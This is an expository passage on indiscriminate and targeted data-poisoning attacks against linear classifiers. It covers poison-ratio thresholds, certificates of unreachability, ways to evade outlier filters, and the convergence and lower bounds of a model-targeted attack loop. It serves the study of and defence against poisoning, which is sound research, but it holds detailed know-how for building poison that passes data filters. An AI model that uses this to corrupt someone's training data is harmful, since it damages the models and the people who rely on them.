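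An attacker who can add only 3 poisoned points to the 100 clean ones cannot make the unregularised one-weight logistic learner reach a weight of 1, which requires 51 points. A weight of 1/16 requires a ratio of poisoned to clean points of only about 0.028, so 3 points are enough if they lie at about x = 14.8, which is about 59 times as far from zero as the clean points. The resulting model still misclassifies all 100 clean points, but it gives their correct label a probability of 49.6%, compared with 43.8% for a weight of 1. As the ratio shrinks, the distance required grows roughly in inverse proportion.

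An attacker who can insert inputs of any length can therefore produce any decision boundary through the origin with any positive ratio of poison. A defence against this attack has to limit how far away the poisoned points can be, as data filters try to do.

A bias term complicates the argument because its input is always 1, so the attacker cannot scale it up. Under the logistic loss, one point changes the bias gradient by less than 1. If 90 of 100 clean labels are +1 and the target's scores are all close to zero, the average clean gradient for the bias is about −0.4. Three poisoned points can offset this average by less than 0.03, wherever they lie. So shrinking the weights and the bias together does not help the attacker here, even though τ approaches zero. With a bias, τ is still a lower bound, but the attacker may be unable to reach it.

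A preprint of *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) gives a small example of how scaling matters. The clean data are the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels +1, −1 and +1, and the logistic learner has one weight and a bias. Training on these data gives a weight of zero and a bias of ln 2, so the probability of label +1 is 2/3 for every input. The target keeps the zero weight and doubles the bias, which raises the probability to 4/5. It predicts the same label as the clean model for every input, yet its threshold is about 0.66 (the preprint rounds it to 0.67).

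Counting labels gives almost the same result. Two extra points at input 0 with label +1 make four positive labels out of five, so the ratio needed is 2/3. This differs slightly from τ because the bias input is fixed at 1, which gives every positive point a margin of 2 ln 2, or about 1.386, instead of the ideal 1.2785. The pull is slightly weaker at that margin.

Lu and colleagues ran their attack on this target at a ratio of 0.52, and it failed at every learning rate they tried. When they divided the target by 1.1, its threshold fell to 0.51 and the attack succeeded immediately.

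They also halved a target for logistic regression on all ten handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. The target came from overwriting the model's parameters, and it lowered accuracy by 70.87 percentage points. Halving it reduced τ from 1.15 to 0.54 and made poisoning more harmful at every ratio they tested:

| Poison ratio | Accuracy drop, original target | Accuracy drop, halved target |
|---|---|---|
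| 0.03 | 22.97 points | 44.11 points |
| 0.1 | 63.83 points | 67.22 points |
| 1 | 67.01 points | 79.55 points |

These thresholds use the two-class formula. The minimum that Lu and colleagues prove for ten classes is about a quarter as large. Even with that smaller minimum, neither target is reachable at a ratio of 0.03, yet poison aimed at the halved target lowered the model's accuracy by 44 points at that ratio. Halving the target's weights does not change its predictions, so both targets would cause the same drop in accuracy. The drop at a ratio of 1 is larger than that, so training must have returned a different, less accurate model.

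The published abstract states that attacks can achieve certain target parameters only above the threshold. This is correct, whereas the abstract of a March 2023 draft made the broader claim that poisoning attacks "become effective only when the poisoning ratio exceeds our threshold". A less confident target with the same boundary can be just as harmful and need much less poison. Lu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, which includes this work, describes the framework as quantifying the fundamental limits of poisoning attacks, though for linear classifiers those limits apply to exact parameters.

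### Experiments with two classes

An attack on a given target must fail below τ, so experiments mainly test whether a practical attack succeeds above it. Lu and colleagues use an algorithm called gradient cancelling. It initializes the poisoned points as a random sample of clean points, keeps their labels, and repeatedly adjusts their inputs to shrink the total gradient at the target. Lu and colleagues then retrain the model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together.

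Their simplest dataset is the logical OR function in two dimensions, with each of its four points repeated 50 times with a little random noise. Logistic regression classifies these 200 samples perfectly. They computed τ for a grid of two-weight targets that misclassify every sample, and ran the attack on each target at various ratios. They measured the retrained model's accuracy and the length of the total gradient at the target, which is zero if the poison works exactly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0% only when the ratio was at least τ, and the gradient changed clearly at the same ratio.

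The other two datasets have more dimensions. One has 1,000 synthetic Gaussian samples with 10 features, and the other contains only the 1s and 7s from MNIST. Lu and colleagues measured the total gradient at the target for both. For the Gaussian data, they also compared accuracy after poisoning with accuracy after overwriting the parameters directly. Poisoning did about as much damage as overwriting once the ratio passed τ, but the transition was less exact than on the OR data. As the number of dimensions grew, the attack tended to need a ratio higher than τ.

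Lu and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the difficulty of optimisation in higher dimensions. The proof supports this explanation, at least for models without a bias, because the point (t/s)g_c reaches the target at τ in any number of dimensions. Keeping the labels fixed does not explain the gap in these models, because x with label +1 and −x with label −1 have the same gradient.

Solutions are also likely to be hard to find by search near τ. At a ratio of exactly τ, the poison's average pull must equal the greatest possible pull, so every poisoned point must have a margin of 1.2785. If one point misses that margin, no other point can make up the difference. Extra poison allows the margins to vary, so there are more solutions to find.

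### A loss with an all-or-nothing outcome

In these examples the threshold comes from c, the greatest outward pull. For the smoothed perceptron loss that Lu and colleagues study, c is zero:

- l(m) = −(4m + 1)e^(−2) for m ≤ −½
- l(m) = e^(1/m) for −½ ≤ m < 0
- l(m) = 0 for m ≥ 0

The slope is negative for every misclassified point and zero for every other. The product m·l′(m) is therefore positive when m is negative and zero otherwise, which gives a = 0 and b = ∞. Since s is an average of these products, it cannot be negative.

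If the target misclassifies any clean point, s is positive and the theorem requires a poison share of at least s/(s − 0) = 1. The attacker must replace all the clean data, because poisoned points can only pull the weights inward. If the target misclassifies no clean point, s is zero and the theorem does not apply. Every clean point then has slope zero, so g_c is zero too. The clean data already satisfy the cancellation condition, and adding copies of them as poison preserves it at any ratio, so the attack succeeds at any positive poison share. Lu and colleagues state the same two outcomes, and the signs agree with their theorem.

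This loss is a poor defence, even though no attacker can make the learner settle on a nonzero model that misclassifies a clean training point. The loss is not calibrated. For a smooth margin loss, calibration amounts to a negative slope at margin zero. Lu and colleagues note that calibrated losses usually have a threshold share strictly between 0 and 1. With zero weights, every margin is zero, so the loss is zero on any training set. An attacker can make zero weights the only minimum by choosing as many linearly independent inputs as there are weights and including each one with both labels. Any model with zero loss must then score all these inputs at zero, which forces every weight to zero. For a model with 10 weights, 20 poisoned points are enough, however many clean points there are.

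## Poisoned points that must pass a data filter

The thresholds for linear classifiers assume that the attacker can insert input vectors of any length. In practice inputs are restricted. A word count must be a non-negative integer, for example, and many defenders discard outliers before training. Each restriction shrinks the feasible set F, which leaves fewer gradients that can cancel those of the clean data. Some targets above the threshold τ then become unreachable, and even reaching a given decision boundary may require a minimum ratio of poison.

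### A test for any feasible set

Suppose F is closed and bounded, and let g(z) be the gradient at the target w of the loss on a point z. By the theorem of Lu and colleagues, w is unreachable at share λ exactly when zero lies outside the convex set of total gradients. A plane then separates zero from the set, so every total gradient has a positive component along some direction v. An average of poison gradients cannot reach further against v than the best single point does. So w is reachable at share λ if and only if every direction v satisfies

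(1 − λ) v·g_c + λ min v·g(z) ≤ 0,

where the minimum is over the points z in F. A single direction that fails is a certificate of unreachability. With a regulariser, the left side gains the inner product of v with the regulariser's gradient.

If the clean gradient g_c has a positive component v·g_c along a direction v, and one allowed point can push against v by at most P, then the poison ratio ε must be at least v·g_c/P. With unlimited inputs, only v = w can give a positive minimum for ε, but with limited inputs any direction can.

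For example, take the hinge loss and the target w = (0.05, 0). Suppose every clean margin is below 1, the clean gradient is g_c = (1, −3), and the attacker can insert any input of length up to 10 with either label. These inputs have margins of at most 0.5, so their gradients can be any vector of length up to 10. Along w, the clean gradient has component 1 and a poisoned point's gradient can have component −10, so cancellation requires a ratio of only 0.1. Along g_c, the clean component is √10 ≈ 3.16, so cancellation requires a ratio of 0.316. At a ratio of 0.2, the direction g_c therefore certifies that w is unreachable. At 0.316, copies of the input (3.16, −9.49) with label +1 cancel the clean gradient.

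An attacker or defender can avoid trying every direction by using a search that Lu and colleagues describe, based on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. At each step, the search takes the current total gradient as v, finds the allowed point whose gradient most strongly opposes v, and moves some of the poison's weight to that point. If the inequality fails for v at any step, v is a certificate that the target is unreachable, and the search can stop. If the target is reachable, the total gradient shrinks toward zero.

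### When the inner minimum is easy to find

Each step of this search requires minimising v·g(z) over F. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the gradient is −yx when the margin is below 1, so the task for each label is to maximise y v·x subject to y w·x ≤ 1. If the inputs of each class form a convex set, the problem is convex. For pixels between 0 and 1, it is a linear programme with one constraint beyond the pixel limits, and sorting the pixels by a ratio of coefficients solves it.

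For the logistic loss, the attacker maximises y v·x/(1 + e^(y w·x)). Wherever this quantity is positive, its logarithm is concave, so standard convex optimisation methods find the maximum. If v·g_c is positive and no allowed point makes the quantity positive, v is already a certificate.

The hinge-loss problem is harder with integer inputs. If each feature must be 0 or 1, it becomes a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general, although solvers handle many large instances. Lu and colleagues note that the inner problem is often non-convex, particularly for neural networks. A local search may then miss the strongest poisoned point, which would invalidate a certificate based on its result. Using a lower bound on the minimum is safe, because it can only make the test less likely to produce a certificate.

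### A minimum ratio for a decision boundary

An attacker can scale down the weights to use less poison, but must then insert very long inputs. A cap on input length therefore gives a lower bound on ε that holds for every scale of the weights.

Suppose the learner uses the hinge or logistic loss without a bias term. Let t be a point's signed distance from the target boundary, positive on the correct side. Suppose the clean points' average t is −d, where d > 0, and every inserted input has length at most B. Let p(m) be the absolute value of the loss's slope at margin m, so p never increases as m rises.

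Along the unit vector w/‖w‖, a clean point's gradient is −t p(‖w‖t). This is at least −t p(0). For a misclassified point, −t is positive and the slope is at least p(0). For a correctly classified point, −t is negative and the slope is at most p(0). Averaging over the clean data gives a push of at least d p(0). A poisoned point can push back by at most B p(0), because its distance from the boundary is at most B. The two can cancel only if

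ε ≥ d/B.

The bound does not depend on the length of w, so shrinking the weights does not help. It still holds with a regulariser, which pulls the weights in the same direction as the clean data does.

With d = 2 and B = 10, the ratio must be at least 0.2, or 20 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones. Suppose all 100 clean points lie exactly 2 units on the wrong side, directly opposite w. Nineteen poisoned points are too few at every scale. Twenty are also too few under the logistic loss, because the loss is slightly less steep at the poisoned points than at the misclassified clean ones. Twenty-one copies of an input of length 10 are enough, and training returns weights of length 0.008.

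In the earlier one-weight example, where d is 0.25, three poisoned inputs of about 14.8 could produce the boundary. If no input may exceed 1 in size, the attacker needs at least 25 points. For the original target weight of 1, the same cap raises the minimum only from 51 points to 53.

A bias term moves the boundary away from the origin, but the same argument works if B is replaced by the greatest distance from the target boundary at which the attacker can place a point. The bound is often weaker than the full test. In the example with g_c = (1, −3), the bound is only 0.1, but the target needs 0.316. The bound is also uninformative when correctly classified points outweigh the misclassified ones, so that the average distance is on the correct side. This may well happen for a target with a 25% error rate.

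### Filters as feasible sets

Lu and colleagues clipped poisoned MNIST images to the range of the clean data. For logistic regression at a poison ratio of 0.03, clipping reduced the accuracy lost to poisoning from 22.8 to 11.3 percentage points. At a ratio of 1, it reduced the loss from 67.0 to 29.0 points, only slightly more than the 26.8 points lost to clipped poison at a ratio of 0.1.

Outlier filters impose more complicated limits. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang test five:

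| Filter | Points it removes |
|---|---|
| L2 | Those far from the mean of their class |
| Slab | Those far from their class mean along the line joining the two means |
| Loss | Those with a high loss under a model trained on all the data |
| SVD | Those with a large component outside the main directions of the data |
| k-NN | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

Once their parameters are fixed, the first four filters allow a convex set of inputs for each class. The k-NN filter does not, but an attacker can evade it by placing many poisoned points close together. The loss filter depends on the model that training will produce, which an attacker normally cannot predict. An attacker with a target model can instead require each poisoned point to have a low loss under that model.

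### Two locations are enough

Koh and colleagues prove that if n poisoned points can produce a model, then at most n points at two locations, one per class, can produce it too. The result applies to two-class SVMs and logistic regression, and it requires that the feasible set for each class be fixed and convex and that fractional copies of points be allowed.

The proof works by replacing two inputs of the same class with their average, weighted by the size of the loss's slope at each input. The average stays in the feasible set because the set is convex, and the gradient there points in the same direction as the sum of the two original gradients. For the logistic loss, the logarithm of the slope's size is concave, so the merged input never needs more copies than the points it replaces. The result extends to other smooth, convex margin losses with the same concavity property.

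For example, in logistic regression with a target weight of 1, two poisoned inputs, 0 and 2, both labelled +1, have a combined pull of 0.238. The merged input is 0.385, and about 1.53 copies of it supply the same pull. An attacker must use a whole number of copies, so Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, point out that the theorem does not justify restricting an attack to two locations when the number of points in each class is fixed.

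The number of distinct points grows with the number of classes. Koh and colleagues show that k(k − 1) suffice for an SVM with k classes, which is 90 for the ten digit classes.

### Attacks that pass the filters

Koh and colleagues let the attacker add 3% poison, while each filter removed 5% of the points in each class. They chose target models by training on the clean data plus repeated copies of test points with flipped labels. For the hinge loss, finding the best two poisoned inputs for a target is a convex problem once the attacker has decided how many poisoned copies get each label. One of their attacks therefore tries seven splits between the labels.

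When features are word counts, the attack first allows fractional counts, then rounds each one up or down at random so that its average stays the same. Rounding tends to move a point further from its class mean. For example, a count of 0.5 has a square of 0.25, but after rounding to 0 or 1 its average square is 0.5. The attack therefore limits the expected squared distance after rounding, so that fewer points fail the L2 filter.

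The table gives the error rates for SVMs. For Enron and IMDB, the last column shows the result under whichever of the five filters protected the model best. The ten-digit experiment used only the L2 and loss filters.

| Data set | Training points | Features | Clean error | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |
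| MNIST, ten digits | 60,000 | 784 | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| Dogfish (dog and fish images) | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | about 8% |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | little change |

Attacks were much more effective when they could choose the poisoned inputs. An attack on Enron that could only add test points with flipped labels raised the error by about 2 percentage points, even though it faced only the L2 filter. Concentrating the poisoned points also helped. When one of the attacks spread its points out, the loss and SVD filters kept the error on Enron to 11% or less.

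Stronger regularisation shrinks the ball of attainable models, but it did not reliably help the defender. With the Enron poison held fixed, the error under the L2 filter generally rose as regularisation increased. Koh and colleagues suggest that a heavily regularised model has more trouble fitting the clean and poisoned points together. The loss filter became much more effective when the attacker had planned for the hinge loss but the defender trained with the logistic loss.

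These filters also learn from the poisoned data, so an attack can change the feasible set. At 3% poison, the class means hardly change, and updating the feasible set during the attack raised the error on Enron by only a few points. With 30% poison on the 1s and 7s, the same update increased the damage from 1.1 to 7.5 points. A certificate computed for the original feasible set would not cover an attack that changes the filter.

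### Which data sets resist poisoning

A certificate covers only one target. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, instead bound the error of every model that poison can produce. They project the data onto the weight vector of the clean model and measure three quantities:

- Separation is the distance between the projected means of the two classes.
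- Spread is the standard deviation within the classes after projection.
- Size is the difference between the largest and smallest projections of any allowed poisoned input.

For the hinge loss, the bound on the error after poisoning is the clean model's average loss plus ε(1 + size). If the clean loss is 0.05 and ε is 0.03, a size of 2 limits the error to 14%, while a size of 20 limits it only to 68%, which is little protection. The bound holds because the hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified point, so the poisoned model's error on clean data is at most its total loss on the clean and poisoned data. Training minimises this total, so it cannot exceed the clean model's total on the same data.

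Separation and spread affect the first term, since compact, well-separated classes allow a low clean loss. Suya and colleagues find the exact best attack for one feature and two equally common, normally distributed classes, when the learner can choose only the bias and the sign of the weight. This attack puts all the poison, wrongly labelled, at the two ends of the allowed interval. If this reverses the sign of the weight, the classifier gets most points wrong; otherwise, only the boundary shifts. A shift of one standard deviation raises the error from 2.3% to 8.0% when the class means are four standard deviations apart, and from 15.9% to 26.1% when they are two apart.

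They then ran four existing attacks on linear SVMs, with 3% poison and no filter. The table shows the largest increase in error for each data set. Filtered Enron is Enron without the 3% of points nearest the clean boundary, and Adult is a data set of census records.

| Data set | Clean error | Increase, in points | Separation / spread | Separation / size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
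| MNIST, 6s and 9s | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4s and 9s | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Both ratios separate the resistant, moderately vulnerable and highly vulnerable data sets, but clean error does not. The ratios order data sets less reliably within those groups. For logistic regression, for example, Adult has a lower ratio of separation to spread than Dogfish but suffers much less damage. Adult fits the pattern only when the ratios exclude test points that the clean model already misclassifies. The evidence is limited because there are only seven data sets, including three pairs of MNIST digits and two versions of Enron. Suya and colleagues describe the relationship as correlation, not causation.

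Their filter test also suggests that size is only part of the explanation. Applying the L2 and slab filters to Enron increased its ratio of separation to size from 0.01 to 0.11, close to that of the 4s and 9s. But the attack still raised the error by 25.6 points, compared with 6.6 for the 4s and 9s. Enron's ratio of separation to spread stayed near 1.18, so its classes still overlapped heavily after filtering.

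### Searching for the worst reachable model

An upper bound on the error may be far above what any attack can achieve. Costa and colleagues try to compute the worst case directly for regularised logistic regression. Their attacker adds a fixed number of points with fixed labels and features between 0 and 1, and maximises the loss on the clean training data. Finding this maximum is much harder than testing one target, because the weights and the poisoned features are both unknown and are multiplied together. They rewrite the problem so that these products are the only non-convex part.

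Their method needs limits on the weights that any allowed poison can produce. Their general formula limits the length of the weight vector to about 8.3 at C_R = 0.01, in the terms used for the ball of attainable models. The outward-pull argument gives a tighter limit of 5.3, so it could narrow their search. They also bound each weight separately by applying the gradient condition along one axis at a time, which is the same idea as the direction test with v pointing along that axis.

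On eight data sets, the new formulation gave much tighter upper limits on the damage than a direct formulation did in the same computing time. Proving that an attack was the worst possible remained difficult.

With categorical features, a poisoned point must also have the value 1 for exactly one category of each feature and 0 for the others. Earlier attacks on regression treated these values as continuous and rounded them afterwards. Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, choose the categories directly and obtain stronger attacks on both data sets they test. They also prove an upper bound on every weight, based on the clean data and the number of poisoned points. Ridge regression has no such bound when the inserted points are unrestricted. Costa and colleagues report that the exact version of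 this method could find provably optimal attacks only for toy examples.

Restricting the attacker further does not necessarily make the worst case easier to compute. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that when an attacker can change only labels, deciding whether a given number of changes can alter one prediction is NP-complete.

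## An attack that converges to any attainable target, and its lower bound

An attacker who knows that a target is reachable must still work out which points to insert. For convex losses, Suya and colleagues find the points one at a time and prove that the trained model approaches the target. They also prove a lower bound on the number of points any attack needs.

### The attack loop

The attacker starts from the clean data and repeats three steps:

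1. Train a model u on the clean data and all the poison added so far.
2. Find the allowed point on which u's loss exceeds the target's loss by the most.
3. Add that point to the training set.

Each new point raises u's total loss relative to the target's by as much as one point can.

The earlier learner returns the mean. With 90 clean values averaging 0, poisoned values between −1 and 1, and a target mean of 0.07, the attack starts by adding ones, because the largest gap in loss is at 1 while the mean is too low. The seventh one moves the mean to 0.072, just past the target. The largest gap is then at −1, and adding that value lowers the mean to 0.061. The mean keeps crossing the target in steps that shrink as the data set grows. Ten copies of 0.7 would hit the target exactly, but the attack never adds 0.7 because the largest gap is always at one end of the allowed range.

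The attacker can stop when the budget runs out, when the model is close enough to the target, or when the model's accuracy is low enough. Retraining after every added point is slow, but the attacker can add several copies of a point before retraining. On the handwritten 1s and 7s, adding two copies per round roughly halved the running time and lowered the attack's success rate by at most 0.7%.

The difficulty of the second step depends on the loss. The difference between two hinge losses is piecewise linear, so a standard solver can find the largest gap on each piece. With logistic loss, the difference is not concave, and Suya and colleagues search for its maximum by gradient steps from random starting points. They note that a similar convergence guarantee holds if the search always finds at least a fixed fraction of the largest gap.

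That largest gap is the loss-based distance from u to the target w. Writing ℓ(u; z) for the loss of model u on point z, it is

D(u, w) = max over allowed z of [ℓ(u; z) − ℓ(w; z)].

The second step therefore both chooses the next point and measures the attack's progress. For the hinge loss, suppose the absolute values of each model's weights sum to at most r, and the attacker may insert inputs whose entries are all ±1/r. If the distance is d, the absolute differences between the two models' weights sum to at most rd. With r = 10 and d = 0.01, they sum to at most 0.1.

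### Why the trained model approaches the target

The proof treats the attack as a problem in online learning, where a player chooses a model in each round and then incurs a loss that an opponent selects. The player's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. The follow-the-leader strategy always chooses the model with the lowest total loss so far.

In the attack, the opening round's loss is the regularised loss on all N clean points. Each later round adds the loss on one poisoned point plus C_R times the regulariser R. Follow-the-leader then chooses exactly the models that training returns. Since the target w is one fixed model, the trained models' total loss can exceed the target's by at most the regret. Let u_j be the model in round j, D_j its distance to the target, and A the regret after n poisoned points. Moving the clean-data terms to the right gives

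Σ [D_j + C_R(R(u_j) − R(w))] ≤ A + K,

where the sum runs over the n poisoned points. K is the amount by which the target's regularised clean loss exceeds that of the clean model u_c:

K = L(w) − L(u_c) + N C_R(R(w) − R(u_c)).

Here L is the total, unregularised clean loss, and K does not depend on the poison. The regret grows only logarithmically if the regulariser is strongly convex and the loss has bounded slope. After j poisoned points the training set has N + j points, so adding one more moves the model by an amount of order 1/(N + j), and the sum of these movements grows logarithmically. Suya and colleagues warn that without strong convexity the model can change drastically from one round to the next, and the attack may not converge.

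Dividing by n shows that the average bracket is at most (A + K)/n, which tends to zero. But a bracket can be small while D_j is large, if u_j has a much smaller regulariser than the target. Attainability rules this out. Suppose some training set produces w, and u has a smaller regulariser. On that training set, u's average loss must exceed w's by more than C_R(R(w) − R(u)), or training would not have returned w. At least one point has a gap as large as the average, so

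D(u, w) > C_R(R(w) − R(u)).

This is Lemma 1. By the stronger Lemma 2, each bracket is at least γD_j, for a positive constant γ that depends on the target. The average distance is then at most (A + K)/(γn), so at least one round has a distance no larger than this, which is Theorem 1. The best round need not be the last, so the attacker should keep the poison from whichever round came closest.

Lemma 1 does not guarantee the positive γ that Lemma 2 requires. The ratio of D(u, w) to R(w) − R(u) exceeds C_R for every attainable u with R(u) < R(w), but it might come arbitrarily close to C_R, which would make γ zero. The published version of the theorem therefore covers targets that are attainable at a slightly stronger regularisation, C_R(1 + δ) with δ > 0, for which γ can be δ/(1 + δ).

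For the SVM, the 2020 preprint calculates that γ is at least 1 − C_R‖w‖². This bound is positive exactly when w lies inside the ball of attainable models. At C_R = 0.01, γ is at least 0.75 for a target of length 5 but only 0.19 for one of length 9. At length 10, on the edge of the ball, the bound is 0, so it no longer guarantees that γ is positive.

Outside the ball, the inequality no longer guarantees that the distance shrinks. For example, an SVM target of length 20 at C_R = 0.01 has C_R R(w) = 2. A model with zero weights has a loss of 1 on every point, so its distance to the target is at most 1 and its bracket is at most 1 − 2 = −1. The attack could stay at that model for any number of rounds without violating the inequality.

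Different versions of the paper give different rates. The preprint's abstract gives a distance inversely proportional to √n, while its Remark 1 and the conference slides give (log n)/n. The published abstract gives no rate. The logarithmic regret yields the (log n)/n rate, whereas a regret of order √n would yield 1/√n. Increasing the number of poisoned points from 100 to 10,000 divides 1/√n by 10 and (log n)/n by 50.

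The theorem in the main text also omits the regulariser term in K, which the preprint's appendix includes. The omission does not affect the rate, but the term can be large. The term adds 1,050 to K with 10,000 clean points, C_R = 0.01, a target of length 5 and a clean model of length 2.

### A lower bound from one rival model

Suppose n poisoned points make training return w. No rival model u can then have a lower total loss on the combined data. If u fits the clean data better, the poison has to make up the difference, and each point can contribute at most D(u, w). Without a regulariser, this gives

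n ≥ (L(w) − L(u)) / D(u, w).

If the target's total clean loss is 500, the rival's is 100, and the rival's loss exceeds the target's by at most 4 on any allowed point, the attacker needs at least (500 − 100)/4 = 100 poison points. With 99, the attacker can reduce the difference of 400 by at most 396, so the rival still has the lower total loss.

The regulariser changes both parts of the fraction. Theorem 2 states that n is at least

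[L(w) − L(u) + N C_R(R(w) − R(u))] / [D(u, w) − C_R(R(w) − R(u))].

If the same example has 1,000 clean points, C_R = 0.01, a target of length 10 and a rival of length 2, the bound becomes (400 + 480)/(4 − 0.48) = 250. If the numerator is positive and the denominator is zero or negative, no amount of poison can produce the target.

Every rival gives a valid lower bound, but some give much higher bounds than others. For the target mean of 0.07, using the clean mean as the rival shows only that the attacker needs at least four values. The mean after six ones, 0.0625, gives a bound of 6.4, so the attacker needs at least seven values, and seven copies of 0.97 are enough. Suya and colleagues calculate the bound for every model the attack passes through and keep the highest.

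The highest bound over all rivals is exact if the loss is convex, the feasible set is closed and bounded, and the attacker can use fractional copies of points. This follows from the minimax theorem, which implies that if for every rival some batch of n points makes the target at least as good, then a single batch does so for all rivals.

If the largest gap is unbounded, the lower bound is zero and therefore uninformative. In the unregularised example, raising the gap from 4 to 400 lowers the bound from 100 points to one, and an infinite gap lowers it to zero. Suya and colleagues interpret a bound of zero as a sign that the attacker is very powerful and may need only a few points, perhaps one. That is true of ridge regression, but linear classifiers still have the threshold τ when inputs can be arbitrarily long. The gap is then infinite for most rivals but finite for a shrunken copy of the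 target.

For example, the earlier hinge-loss target with a margin of −0.25 on each of 100 clean points has a total loss of 125, while the model with zero weights has a total loss of 100. The zero-weight model's loss is 1 on every point, so it exceeds the target's by at most 1. The bound is therefore (125 − 100)/1 = 25 points, which matches τ. A search that excludes shrunken copies of the target would return a bound of zero.

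### How close the attack comes to the bound

In their 2021 experiments, Suya and colleagues attacked linear SVMs on three data sets. For the Adult census records, they grouped people into 20 clusters and chose three in which the clean model correctly classified every low-income person. Each target classifier misclassified all the low-income people in one of these clusters. For the other two data sets, images of the digits 1 and 7 and images of dogs and fish, the target classifiers had a chosen overall test error.

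| Data set | Clean training points | Target | Poisoned points used | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15,682 | Cluster 0 | 1,866 | 1,667 |
| Adult | 15,682 | Cluster 1 | 2,097 | 1,831 |
| Adult | 15,682 | Cluster 2 | 2,163 | 1,863 |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 5% error | 1,737 | 874 |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 10% error | 5,458 | 3,850 |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 15% error | 6,192 | 4,904 |
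| Dogfish | 1,800 | 10% error | 32 | 15 |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 20% error | 89 | 45 |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 30% error | 169 | 83 |

The attacks stopped at a distance of 0.01 from the target on Adult, 0.1 on MNIST and 2.0 on Dogfish, so the Dogfish models approximate their targets much more loosely. The poison ratios are also high. The 15% MNIST target took nearly one poisoned point for every two clean ones.

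The lower bounds apply to the models the attack produced, not to the original targets. Suya and colleagues calculated them by running the attack again with each produced model as the target. They also prove a much weaker bound that covers every model near a given target. With their general limit on the SVM's regulariser, this bound subtracts at least the number of clean points from the numerator. For the 15% MNIST target, the total clean loss is about 5,400 and there are 13,007 clean points, so the numerator is negative and the bound is uninformative.

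On Adult, no attack could have produced the same models with more than 14% fewer points. On the other data sets, the lower bound is between 47% and 79% of the number of points used, so either the attack uses more points than necessary or the bound is too low. The bound peaked midway through the attack and did not improve afterwards, which Suya and colleagues take as a sign that the attack is inefficient. This is weak evidence, because the models produced in one run are only a small sample of the possible rival models.

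The paper gives no lower bounds for logistic regression because its search might miss the largest gap between the two models' losses on a point. This gap is in the denominator, so underestimating it would make the bound too high, and therefore invalid. An overestimate would be safe, and one is easy to get. The difference between two logistic losses on a point is never more than the difference between the two scores, and the largest score difference is easy to calculate when each pixel has a fixed range. Using that score difference in the denominator would give a valid but weaker lower bound.

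### Comparison with the KKT attack

The attack was compared mainly with the KKT attack from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker optimality conditions. The KKT attack relies on the result that two distinct points suffice, and the attacker must fix the number of poisoned points in advance. The table shows test accuracy after both attacks used the same number of points, with lower accuracy meaning a more successful attack. For Adult, the figures cover only the targeted cluster.

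| Learner | Target | KKT attack | Attack of Suya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Adult, cluster 0 | 15.4% | 0.5% |
| SVM | MNIST, 15% error | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| SVM | Dogfish, 30% error | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Logistic regression | Adult, cluster 0 | 24.3% | 0.4% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 15% error | 97.1% | 87.1% |
| Logistic regression | Dogfish, 30% error | 99.5% | 72.5% |

For logistic regression, the KKT attack has to solve a highly non-convex problem, and it barely affected the MNIST and Dogfish models. For SVMs, neither attack always reduced accuracy more. On Adult cluster 0, the KKT attack did better with 80% of the poisoning points, leaving 1.1% accuracy where the newer attack left 2.7%, but its result worsened when it used all of them. The newer attack came much closer to the target. With all the points on that cluster, its distance from the target was less than 2%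 of the KKT attack's.

The number of poisoned points also depended heavily on the choice of target. Both K and the lower bound increase with the target's clean loss, so among targets that do the desired damage, an attacker should prefer the one with the lowest clean loss. Suya and colleagues improved the usual method of generating targets, which flips the labels of points with high loss, by updating the model used to select those points. For the 15% MNIST target, this reduced the total clean loss from 5,428 to 4,642 and the number of poisoned points from 6,762 to 3,206.

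With an improved target and a poison ratio of 0.3, the attack lowered SVM accuracy on the 1s and 7s to 84.3%. The best of three attacks designed to raise error directly lowered it only to 92.9%. The advantage is smaller when there is less poison. In a 2023 comparison at 3% poison, Suya and colleagues found that this attack, the KKT attack and two others performed similarly in most cases.

### Later tests and extensions

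Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, tested the method on thousands of subpopulations, again with linear SVMs. The attacker aimed to make the model misclassify at least half of a chosen group. They first ran the attack with several targets per group, then ran it again with the resulting models as targets. Finally, they tried the KKT attack with fewer points than the first attack used.

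| Data | First pass best | Second pass best | KKT attack best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, two features | 8,581 | 3,736 | 0 |
| Adult | 2,733 | 3 | 0 |

The second pass can help because the model that the first pass produces may achieve the attacker's goal with less poison than the original target requires. Rose and colleagues could not explain why the second pass helped so often on the synthetic data and almost never on Adult. In most cases the number of points used was close to the lowest bound among the targets they had tried. They conclude that choosing better targets is likely to save more poison than finding better ways to reach a given target. Each bound applies only to its own target, so an untried model might achieve the attacker's goal with less poison.

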